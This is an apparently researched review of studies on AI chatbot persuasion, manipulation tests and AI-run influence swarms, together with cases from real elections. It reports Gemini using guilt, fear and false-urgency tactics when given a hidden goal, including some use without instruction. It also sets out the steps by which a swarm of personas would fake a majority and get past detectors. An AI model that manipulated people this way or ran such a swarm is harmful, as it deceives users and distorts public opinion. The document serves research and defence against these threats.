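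Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far opinion would move if somebody used every method at once. They trained a program to predict which combinations of model, instruction, post-training and personal information would be most persuasive, and used it to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect. The program based each prediction on data from other conversations, so it could not simply pick those that happened to go well. Opinion moved by 15.9 points on average in the selected conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the chatbot at the start.

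The "opposition voters" in this last group were British adults who disagreed with a policy statement, not supporters of one party who switched to another. People who start out opposed can also move further toward agreement, and even an average version of the chatbot shifted them by 15.2 points. The researchers measured the change immediately after the conversation, so the estimate is good evidence of what a skilled operator could achieve with a willing listener in one sitting. It doesn't measure how many people such an operator could get to listen.

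The 500 conversations also show the trade-off at its worst. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each, compared with 5.6 across the whole study, and 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall.

### Voters in real election campaigns

People may be easier to persuade about hospital funding than about a candidate they have supported for years. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments on elections that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay respectful, rely on facts and adapt its case to what each person cared about.

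Participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that the model moved participants by "a couple of percentage points", which he called "not a huge effect". The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot arguing for the candidate a person liked less moved opinions by about 10 points.

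Americans had probably heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot had little to add, while Canadians and Poles may have known less about their candidates. If that is right, chatbots would have the most influence in votes that people know little about, such as local elections and referendums on technical questions. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

About a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost. The models also made more errors for one side than for the other, which Vargiu and Nai, in comments quoted by Nature Asia, warn can happen even when a model is instructed to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They also rated candidates rather than casting votes, and a person whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 points will probably still vote for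 the other one.

### Chatbots against champions and canvassers

Persuasive chatbots are a new danger mainly if they persuade people better, or much more cheaply, than the humans campaigns can already hire. A second group led by Hackenburg tested this in four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and are reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked to a human persuader, a persuasive AI model or, in the control group, a chatbot on a non-political subject. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data, so they could not choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

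The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them. The AI still beat every group on political issues:

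| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

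In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to train against the AI that had beaten them. They could practise on it, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

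A debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much.

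The AI seems to have won by delivering more information faster, rather than through any special insight into people. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and the AI had no clear advantage once the researchers accounted for that number. The researchers shortened the messages and delayed them at the same time, so the test does not show which change mattered. More claims might persuade because each one adds something, because one of them happens to suit the listener, or because a long list looks impressive.

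The AI's lead also depends on the conversations being typed. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or write a reply while they waited, as a campaign worker with a file of ready answers could. The AI might lose much of its lead in a telephone call, because it and a person would both have to speak at a pace the listener could follow. The researchers have not yet tested speech.

### From opinions to money

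The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The increase from the AI was more than three times as large, but this does not mean that people who talked to the AI gave three times as much.

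A donation is stronger evidence than a rating because it costs the person money. But giving away part of a £1 windfall to a famous children's charity is easy, and few people object to it in principle, so it is a different kind of decision from changing a vote. The researchers also cite their earlier work, which found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information affect political action less than opinion.

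In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered questions about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of their conversations had taken place about ten months earlier. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

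Remarkably, one conversation still had an effect after ten months. But a manipulator who wanted to change a country permanently would need much more than 1.9 points, and would probably have to keep talking to people. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares chatbots with advertisements because most campaigns reach voters through advertisements. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models from four companies. The first, in August 2025, measured Americans' support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. Participants either watched a 30- to 60-second video advertisement in favour of the policy or discussed it with a chatbot that supported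 it. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8.

These numbers look larger than those in the British studies partly because they are the share of people who support the policy, while the British studies averaged ratings on a long scale. By the first measure, someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts as fully persuaded.

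The evidence on the second issue is weaker. The researchers meant to show some people a video advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault displayed a blank page instead. They therefore used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants, which gave the advertisement an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no advertisement. The researchers therefore compared only four of the seven models with an advertisement, and they made that comparison within a single experiment on only one issue.

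Earlier research by the same three researchers and several colleagues had found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign material, and they attribute the change to better models. That is plausible, but their chatbots also had far more time than the video. The model wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while the video lasted at most a minute. An advertisement can also reach people who never asked to see it. The chatbot is more persuasive per person reached, but a campaign has a fixed budget, and a brief video seen by millions may still be the better purchase.

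### Tests for manipulation

In all these experiments, the researchers asked the AI to argue a case. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing manipulation by giving the model a hidden goal. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investment and health. In the investment task, for example, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, both fictional, and the model's hidden goal was to push them towards one of them.

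Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and this model was not supposed to deceive them or make up facts. The cards the control group read also argued for one side, so the results measure how much the model adds to ordinary one-sided information.

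In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to do so, and in 8.8 per cent without such instructions. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary use, because it suggests that a company could get some manipulation merely by giving an assistant a sales target. However, another language model counted the tactics, and the researchers had checked its reliability only for conversations about policy.

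More manipulation usually did not bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. Neither version significantly affected whether people gave up part of their bonus for a political cause. The model was most effective on investment, where it also affected how people used their own bonus. It was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen the views of people who already leaned towards the model's choice. The version with those instructions changed more people's minds about health than the cards or the other version did.

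Replies that appealed to guilt or fear were associated with less change of opinion, while replies that attacked outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. This does not show which tactics work, because the model might have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, and the resistance would then explain the smaller change. The researchers also examined many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links may be due to chance.

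Results from India often differed from those in Britain and the United States, which were more alike. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health, but fewer became more convinced of what they already believed. Most other persuasion experiments study people in rich Western countries, so their results may not generalize well to populations elsewhere.

Some laboratories avoid the cost of recruiting people by using language models as the audience. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 tests of opinion reversal, for example, measured how well one model could change another model's stated view. Such tests are cheap to repeat for every new release, but they only measure how easily models are persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues ran both simulated and real conversations, and found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants. Tests with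 simulated audiences can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves towards people, which is a separate problem from whether people would believe it.

### Conversations outside the survey

The participants in these studies were paid to take part, but that does not make their reactions fake. In the study with 76,977 participants, people could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. The results cover only people who have a conversation, so to estimate the effect on an electorate, researchers must also estimate how many people would have one.

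Participants might also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers a good reply, since people who were merely being polite would be unlikely to give the same answer ten months later. This argument supports the small lasting effect more than the large immediate one. Some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness, and some may have been real changes of mind that faded.

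In most of these experiments, one persuader had the listener's full attention for several minutes and nobody argued the other side. Real campaigns have opponents, who would tend to reduce the effect. But the persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and people often trust a friend's message more than a stranger's. Some people now regard a chatbot as a friend. An assistant that had helped someone through a divorce might be able to influence her in ways that no ten-minute experiment would detect.

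Above all, the experiments mostly test open argument, whereas many fears about manipulation concern hidden influence. A slanted assistant would change what people know by leaving things out over hundreds of conversations about other subjects. A swarm of fake accounts would make a view look popular. Among the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, telling the chatbot to stress that other people agreed was less persuasive than telling it to supply facts. But a chatbot's claim that the neighbours agree is very different from a year of watching forty apparent neighbours in a town's online group come round to the same opinion.

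## Estimating the effect on a whole population

To estimate the effect on a country from the effect of one conversation, researchers need to know how many people a manipulator could reach, how many of them would act on a changed opinion and how long the change would last. For one-to-one persuasion, they can multiply a few numbers, though those numbers are uncertain. The effect of fake agreement is harder to calculate because it depends on what people believe about one another.

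### From one conversation to an electorate

The number of votes that a campaign gains through direct persuasion is roughly:

number of voters × share reached × share of those reached who change their vote × share of the changes that last

If a campaign in a country of 50 million voters gets 10 per cent of them to talk to its chatbot, it reaches 5 million people. If 5 per cent of those people change their vote, 250,000 votes change. If 40 per cent of those changes last until election day, the campaign gains 100,000 votes, or 0.2 per cent of the electorate. An opponent whose equally persuasive chatbot reaches half as many people gains 50,000 votes, which halves the first campaign's advantage. These inputs are illustrative, not forecasts.

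In a race between two candidates, each voter who switches from the leader to the other candidate cuts the lead by two votes. So 100,000 switchers can overturn any lead smaller than 200,000 votes, or smaller than 100,000 if the opponent responds as described. If 35 million people vote, a lead of 200,000 is about 0.6 per cent of the vote, so the campaign could decide only a very close election. But the location of the votes can matter more than their number. George W. Bush won the American presidency in 2000 because he carried Florida by 537 votes.

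The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore those whose true values could be many times larger or smaller than estimated.

| Change to the example | Votes gained |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 |
| 15 per cent of the changes last, instead of 40 | 37,500 |
| 1 in 100 people change their vote, instead of 5 | 20,000 |
| The campaign reaches 0.9 per cent of voters, instead of 10 | 9,000 |
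| The campaign reaches 60 per cent of voters | 600,000 |

The 15 per cent is close to the share of the AI's effect on political opinions that remained after ten months in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. The 0.9 per cent is the response that Chen and colleagues got when they advertised a chatbot on social media. A company whose assistant most people already use might reach 60 per cent. Reach therefore varies more than 60-fold between manipulators, far more than persuasiveness varies between the leading models.

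The formula leaves out people who pass an argument on to their friends, which would add votes, and people who resent the attempt to persuade them and vote the other way, which would subtract them. It also treats each person as having one conversation.

### Why a shift in opinion is not a share of votes

Suppose people vote for a candidate once they rate her above 50 out of 100, and a chatbot raises everyone's rating by three points. Only those who rated her between 47 and 50 change their vote. If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that is 3 per cent of voters. In a country where most people rate each candidate near 0 or near 100, almost nobody changes their vote.

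A single experiment can give very different estimates depending on how the effect is measured. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. It moved people's average answer to three related questions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that shift, more than half, remained five weeks later. The share of people who agreed with the statement about fees rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that rise, less than two fifths, remained after five weeks.

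Neither number measures a change in votes. A person who now supports lower fees for immigrants may still vote for a candidate who opposes lowering the fees, because she cares more about taxes or has always voted for the same party.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign has to pay to start each conversation, so Chen and colleagues measured that cost. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting Americans to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74, and 55 people wrote at least one message. When they offered each participant one dollar, they got 102 conversations for about $264. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To estimate the cost per persuaded voter, they assumed that every 100 conversations would produce five lasting supporters, because that was the effect that remained after five weeks.

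A video advertisement costs much less per viewer, but people at home pay less attention to it than people in an experiment do. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 per cent.

| Method | Cost per person reached, in dollars | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter, in dollars |
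| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement | 3.68 | 5 | 74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering one dollar | 2.64 | 5 | 53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | 2.39 | 5 | 48 |
| Video, if 1 per cent of its effect survives | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Video, if 14 per cent of its effect survives | 0.05 | 0.7 | 7 |

The last row applies the median expert's answer to the same prices, which makes advertisements cheaper than chatbots. Chen and colleagues report the opposite, with chatbots costing 48 to 74 dollars per persuaded voter and advertisements 100. But they assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive outside the experiment as in it, while the video would lose 99 per cent of its effect. They acknowledge that this could favour the chatbot, since people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than those recruited through Prolific, so the study does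 not establish that chatbots are cheaper.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that newer chatbots had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a video on the same immigration question. If that advantage lasted, the cost of persuading someone with a chatbot would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. The researchers did not measure whether it lasted or make a new cost estimate. All these figures are for persuading someone to support a policy, although Chen and colleagues call them costs per vote. Changing a vote would probably cost more.

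Chen and colleagues thought that scale was a bigger obstacle than price. Prolific had about 110,000 active American members, of whom 5,500 could be persuaded. When the researchers showed the paid invitation to 8,253 people on Meta, only 73 wrote two or more messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 voters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The invitation would therefore persuade about 440 people per million shown it, and the video about 500. Advertising is clearly easier to scale only if more than 1 per cent of its effect survives, which the median expert believed it would.

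At 48 to 74 dollars each, the 100,000 votes in the earlier example would cost between 5 and 7 million dollars. That is a tiny part of the 15 billion dollars spent on the 2024 American elections, so a shortage of willing listeners would limit a large campaign before a shortage of money did. People already talk to a popular assistant, so the company that runs it would pay only for computing. That cost about five cents per conversation in the study, or about one dollar per persuaded voter on the same assumptions.

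### How a swarm would work

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe a way to influence people who never agreed to talk to a chatbot. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have stable identities, coordinate, adapt, need very little human supervision and can work across several platforms. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a set of accounts that reposts the same messages on a schedule is not a swarm of this kind, and neither is a team of people who use AI to help them run many accounts.

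Suppose an operator wants a country to believe that its electoral commission is corrupt. Put in steps, the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe would work like this:

1. The operator creates thousands of personas, each with a face, a background and a memory of what it has written. They chat about ordinary subjects for months.
2. Software maps who follows whom and identifies communities that might be receptive. The personas join them, perhaps at the edges of the network, where protest movements often begin.
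3. A central program sets the message and updates it from time to time, but each persona finds its own words. Farmers read about closed rural polling stations and students read about lost postal votes. Because the complaint appears in groups that usually disagree, it looks like a view that crosses party lines.
4. The swarm tries many versions of each message, measures the replies and likes, and passes the most successful versions to every persona.
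5. Some of this text ends up in the data from which developers train later language models, which may then repeat the complaint to people who never saw the original posts.

The swarm has to pass for a crowd of people. If readers know that programs wrote a thousand posts expressing distrust of the electoral commission, the posts give them no evidence of what their neighbours think. In one-to-one argument, by contrast, it made no difference whether Chen and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself as a person or as an AI.

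Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts and called the work "deeply wrong". The experiment showed that undisclosed AI accounts can stay in a community for four months, but it did not show that they can create a false majority there.

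The evidence for coordination comes from simulations. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put ten AI campaigners and 40 ordinary AI users on a simulated platform and asked the campaigners to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The researchers did not tell the campaigners how to coordinate. When the campaigners knew only the goal, 82 per cent of their reposts were of one another's posts. When they also knew who their teammates were, this rose to 96 per cent, about as high as when they met regularly to vote on strategy. However, their audience did not become more varied, and results from 50 simulated users may not hold for a whole country.

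Message testing by swarms on a very large scale is still only a prediction. Advertisers already compare versions of an advertisement, but a swarm would measure replies and likes rather than beliefs, and a post that provokes a thousand angry replies may have persuaded nobody. There is good evidence of attempts to seed training data, but not of their effect. No one has shown that a swarm can carry out all five steps together for years and change what a country's people believe.

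### How many fake supporters make a majority

Suppose that 1,000 real people comment on a proposal, 400 in favour and 600 against. An operator who adds 200 fake supporters makes the two sides equal, and any larger number creates an apparent majority in favour. Adding 250, for example, raises apparent support from 40 per cent to 52 per cent (650 of 1,250), although no real person has changed their mind.

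If a share p of N real commenters supports a view, the operator needs more than N × (1 − 2p) fake supporters to make it look like the majority view. At 45 per cent real support, that is just over 100 per 1,000 real commenters, and at 10 per cent it is just over 800. Creating the appearance of near-unanimity takes many more. If 40 per cent of 1,000 real commenters support the view, the operator needs 1,400 fake supporters to show 75 per cent support and 5,000 to show 90 per cent. Swarms are therefore best suited to changing which view appears to have majority support when people are already divided.

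The operator needs few fake accounts because they have to outnumber only the people who comment, and most people read without commenting. The operator needs even fewer if the platform ranks comments by likes and readers see only the top few, because fake accounts can also supply the likes.

Real people can strengthen the illusion by going quiet. If 100 of the 600 opponents think they are outnumbered and stop commenting, visible support rises from 52 per cent to nearly 57. Political scientists call this a spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look even smaller. *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022) cites a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which a relatively low percentage of bots was enough to start one.

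Officials can also misjudge public opinion, even when every comment they receive comes from a real person. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, considers a government agency that invites public comments and checks every commenter's identity. The check keeps out fake people, but many real people may let AI write for them, so officials can no longer take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender cares deeply.

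### Whether an apparent majority changes minds

*Science by social media*, a study of attitudes to climate change, reports that people tend to copy a majority when they are unsure of their own view, and do so more as the majority grows. Copying the majority is sensible if its members made up their minds independently.

What comments say seems to influence people's impressions of majority opinion more than engagement counts do. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, the numbers of likes, reposts and comments beneath false headlines did not affect how widely participants thought others believed the headlines. However, perceived agreement averaged 55 when comments endorsed the headline and 45 when they discredited it. If this holds generally, a swarm that can write convincing comments has an advantage over older services that sell likes.

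Anonymous opinions can also change which answer people choose. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media users* (2025) found that when researchers promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70 per cent of cases. Participants who were less confident in their first answer changed it more often. But if the two opinions start close together, one can overtake the other after very few people change their minds, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure how many people the researchers persuaded.

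*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a swarm's main advantage over older bots. The researchers collected identical posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that a secret elite had planned the Covid-19 pandemic. They then used ChatGPT to rewrite each post in several ways, and showed 1,200 people the identical posts, the rewritten posts or unrelated ones.

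The rewritten posts slightly raised participants' estimates of how many other people believed the campaign's story. The identical posts had no clear effect, but the difference between the two kinds of post was small enough to be due to chance. Neither kind made participants as a whole more likely to believe the claims themselves. In an unplanned analysis, the rewritten posts increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who were already more inclined to believe them.

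This is a weak result, but the test was hard. Most participants had probably already made up their minds about these famous stories, and they saw the posts in a single sitting. People who knew less about a story overestimated its support more after reading the rewritten posts. A swarm might therefore influence people more with a new rumour, about which they have no opinion yet. The experiments suggest that it is easier to mislead people about what others think than to change their own views. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to months of contact with fake neighbours they have come to know.

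### Simulated populations

Releasing a swarm into a real country would be unethical, so some researchers simulate a population instead. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *Science* article on swarms, simulated a social media platform with 10,000 citizens and 1,000 campaign operators, all played by a language model. Each citizen had a score from 0 to 10 for opinions such as trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times with the operators and 13 times without them, and compared the citizens' scores.

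Whenever a citizen saw a relevant post, a language model rated how persuasive it was. A formula multiplied that rating by the citizen's trust in the source, a weight for repetition and several other factors, and changed the citizen's score by the result. About half of the citizens interacted with an operator. Trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more than it did without operators. In a separate campaign with two aims, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points. The attack on public institutions also spread the citizens' scores further apart, so it increased division rather than creating a new consensus.

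The researchers chose the formula, so the size of these shifts depends heavily on their assumptions, and they state that the results do not estimate real persuasion. The simulated swarm was also very large, with one operator for every ten citizens. At that ratio, a country with 50 million people online would need 5 million fake accounts. The simulation is more useful for working out where a campaign might fail, because it records separately whether a post appeared, whether anyone saw it and whether it changed a score.

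A population's average opinion could also shift without any fake accounts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated people on real social networks, some of whom let a language model edit their posts. The edits made posts slightly more favourable to abortion. Average opinion stayed opposed to abortion when nobody used the model, but became more favourable as more people used it. A slanted assistant could therefore influence even people who never use it, because they read what its users post.

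It is not known whether real people would behave like this. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation of group opinion, presents its findings as hypotheses to test on human participants rather than evidence about how they will respond. Language models can imitate some human behaviour, but simulated citizens have no life outside the platform, such as a job or friends.

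### Detecting a swarm

A fake account that behaves sensibly may be impossible to recognise on its own, so investigators look for groups. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes how they link accounts that share the same material, use the same hashtags or post at nearly the same moment more often than chance would explain. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors for such groups continuously and let outsiders audit them. They also propose testing the detectors against simulated swarms, so that defenders can prepare for tactics nobody has used yet. Users could choose to see a warning on posts that probably come from a swarm.

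A well-designed swarm would avoid the obvious signs by having its personas post at irregular times and never copy one another. TeleTwin reports that older bot detectors lose accuracy against a simulated network of accounts run by language models. When Dash and colleagues tested AI-text detectors on their rewritten posts, those detectors also failed.

The accounts' shared message is harder to hide than their shared wording. ChatGPT's rewriting increased the variety of vocabulary in the posts by 44 per cent but reduced their similarity in meaning by only about 7 per cent. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the campaigners' posts scored about 0.9 for similarity of meaning, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. A detector that compares meaning might therefore catch accounts that a word-based detector would miss. But the simulated campaigners were not trying to look independent,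 and Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate the patterns of genuine movements.

Genuine movements can also look coordinated. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that thousands of people may share the same joke or slogan within an hour because they find it funny or are angry about the same thing. Even a detector with a small error rate can therefore flag more real users than fake ones. Suppose that a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a swarm, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users. It will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones. If the platform bans them all, more than nine in ten of the banned accounts will belong to real users. If it raises the detection threshold to protect those users, it will miss more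 of the swarm.

Schroeder and colleagues therefore also propose stronger proof that a real person runs an account, which would make thousands of personas more expensive to create. They admit that many people lack identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that dissidents may need anonymity for safety. Proof of identity also fails against what Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages that a central AI system has written for them, because every account passes the check. Investigators must then decide whether thousands of citizens repeating a party's arguments are part of a hidden operation or are campaigning for the party.

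## What has been observed in real campaigns and elections

Investigators have documented dozens of attempts since 2023 to influence real populations with AI. They have often established who was responsible and how many people saw the material, but have rarely measured any effect on opinion. No published study has shown that AI changed the result of a national election.

### Fake voices and faces before a vote

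Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, people received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning the call. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received it. Nobody measured how many of them stayed at home, but Biden beat his nearest rival by more than 50,000 votes, so the call could not have changed the winner even if it had stopped everyone who received it from voting.

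The security company Recorded Future counted 82 deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people, made with AI) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. About a quarter promoted financial scams, so the count doesn't measure election interference. It also leaves out any deepfakes the company missed, and doesn't show how many people believed the ones it found.

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some commentators blamed the deepfake. However, most polls had already put his main opponent narrowly ahead, and nobody surveyed voters in a way that could separate the effect of the recording from everything else that happened that week. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast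 showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with more than 60 per cent of the vote, but her lead was so large that the video could have lost her votes without changing the result.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the second round was due. The annulment is the most serious outcome of any case in which officials have alleged AI manipulation.

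The court cited the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but the intelligence documents the government had released mostly describe older methods. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the weeks before the vote, and one man paid other users about $381,000 to promote Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system then showed Georgescu's videos to many more people. The documents do not separate the effect of AI-generated material from that of paid promotion or the platform. They also suggest that a foreign state was involved, but the public evidence for this is thin. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the online campaigns that helped Georgescu.

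The amplification may have introduced Georgescu to voters, but many of them already wanted a candidate like him. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round of the new election in May 2025 and then lost the second. This suggests that the demand for a nationalist was genuine, although anger at the annulment may have increased it.

The case also shows that suspected manipulation can damage a democracy before anyone has measured its effect. The court had to choose between accepting a result that a covert campaign might have produced and cancelling the votes of millions of people who had broken no rule. Romania recovered, by the standard of catastrophe set out earlier, because it held another election that its institutions and most of its public accepted.

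### What AI companies find

Companies that run chatbots can see what their users ask for, so they sometimes catch an influence operation while its operators are still planning it. OpenAI publishes the most detailed accounts. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at the company, devised in 2020. The scale measures how far a message travels, not whether anyone believes it. Category 1 operations stay on one platform and do not spread. Category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, Category 4 operations get into the mainstream media, and Category 5 operations draw comment from politicians or other prominent people. Category 6 operations lead to a change of policy or other concrete action, or call for violence.

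In May 2024, OpenAI rated the first five influence operations it exposed as Category 2 or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The table lists later cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *June 2026 Threat Report* and other reports.

| Operation and date of report | What the operators did | Audience | Category |
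| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-emdash Line, China, October 2025 | Posted comments on several platforms | Often only the network's own accounts replied | 2 |
| Trolling Stone, Russian speakers and a user in Pakistan, February 2026 | Defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles in regional news outlets | 4 |
| No Bell, Russia, February 2026 | Published articles under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist | One page with 3,000 followers, and articles on African news sites | 4 |
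| Fish Food, Russia, February 2026 | Wrote posts for the Rybar network and for accounts with no declared link to it | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post in one batch | 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs, China, June 2026 | Joined American arguments about technology and trade | No spread beyond one platform | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 | Promoted a supposed Israeli institute | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 |
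| Bogus Bylines, Iran, October 2026 | Pitched articles by seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, and little response to comments on social media | 4 for the articles, 2 for social media |
| Dark Clark, Russia, October 2026 | Ran a front research centre and spread forgeries in Latin America | News coverage and comments from politicians in several countries | 5 |

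The Fish Food case is the clearest evidence that the number of people who saw AI-written posts probably depended more on the accounts' followings than on the use of AI. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular appeared on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular on one with 827. OpenAI reached this conclusion because a single prompt had produced all the tweets. This was not a controlled experiment, since the tweets had different wording and the operator may have given the best ones to the largest accounts. But wording alone is very unlikely to have made one tweet 2,600 times as popular as another.

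OpenAI (2025) examined channels that used an AI newsreader to present news about Africa. One video had 63,300 views and another had 87, and the company found no sign that other people had shared the videos or that news organisations had mentioned them. Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that AI increases the amount of content and improves translation but does not solve the main problem of getting that content to people in a way they find credible.

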